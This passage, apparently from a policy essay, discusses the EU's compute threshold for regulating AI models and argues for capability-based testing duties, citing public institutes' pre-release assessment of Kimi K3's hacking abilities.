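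European critics have the opposite complaint. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's lower threshold, and that experts and governments wanted the Commission to update it. Raising it would spare projects like Apertus from rules meant for frontier models. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon can still do harm after companies build better models, even if its marginal risk falls.

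Lawmakers could base the duty to test on what a model can do, and have public institutes test models for developers who can't pay. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3's hacking abilities in the eleven days between its launch and the planned release of its weights, and a charity could wait that long without losing any sales.
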